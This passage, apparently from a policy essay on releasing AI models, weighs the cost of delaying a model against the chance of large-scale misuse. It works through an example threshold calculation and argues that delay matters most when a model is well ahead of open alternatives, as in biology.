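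A developer or official therefore has to weigh a fairly certain small loss against an unlikely large one. Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cost its users $500 million, and that the worst plausible misuse would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that misuse by more than

$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5 percentage points.

None of the tests described here can measure so small a change, and the biology trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about release because they guess differently about the worst case.

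An estimate of marginal risk is useful even when it is close to zero. If equally capable weights are already public, delaying a model's release by six months prevents almost no harm, and its users still lose the $500 million. The case for waiting is strongest when a model is well ahead of every open one in a capability that defenders can't quickly counter. At present, that describes biology better than hacking.
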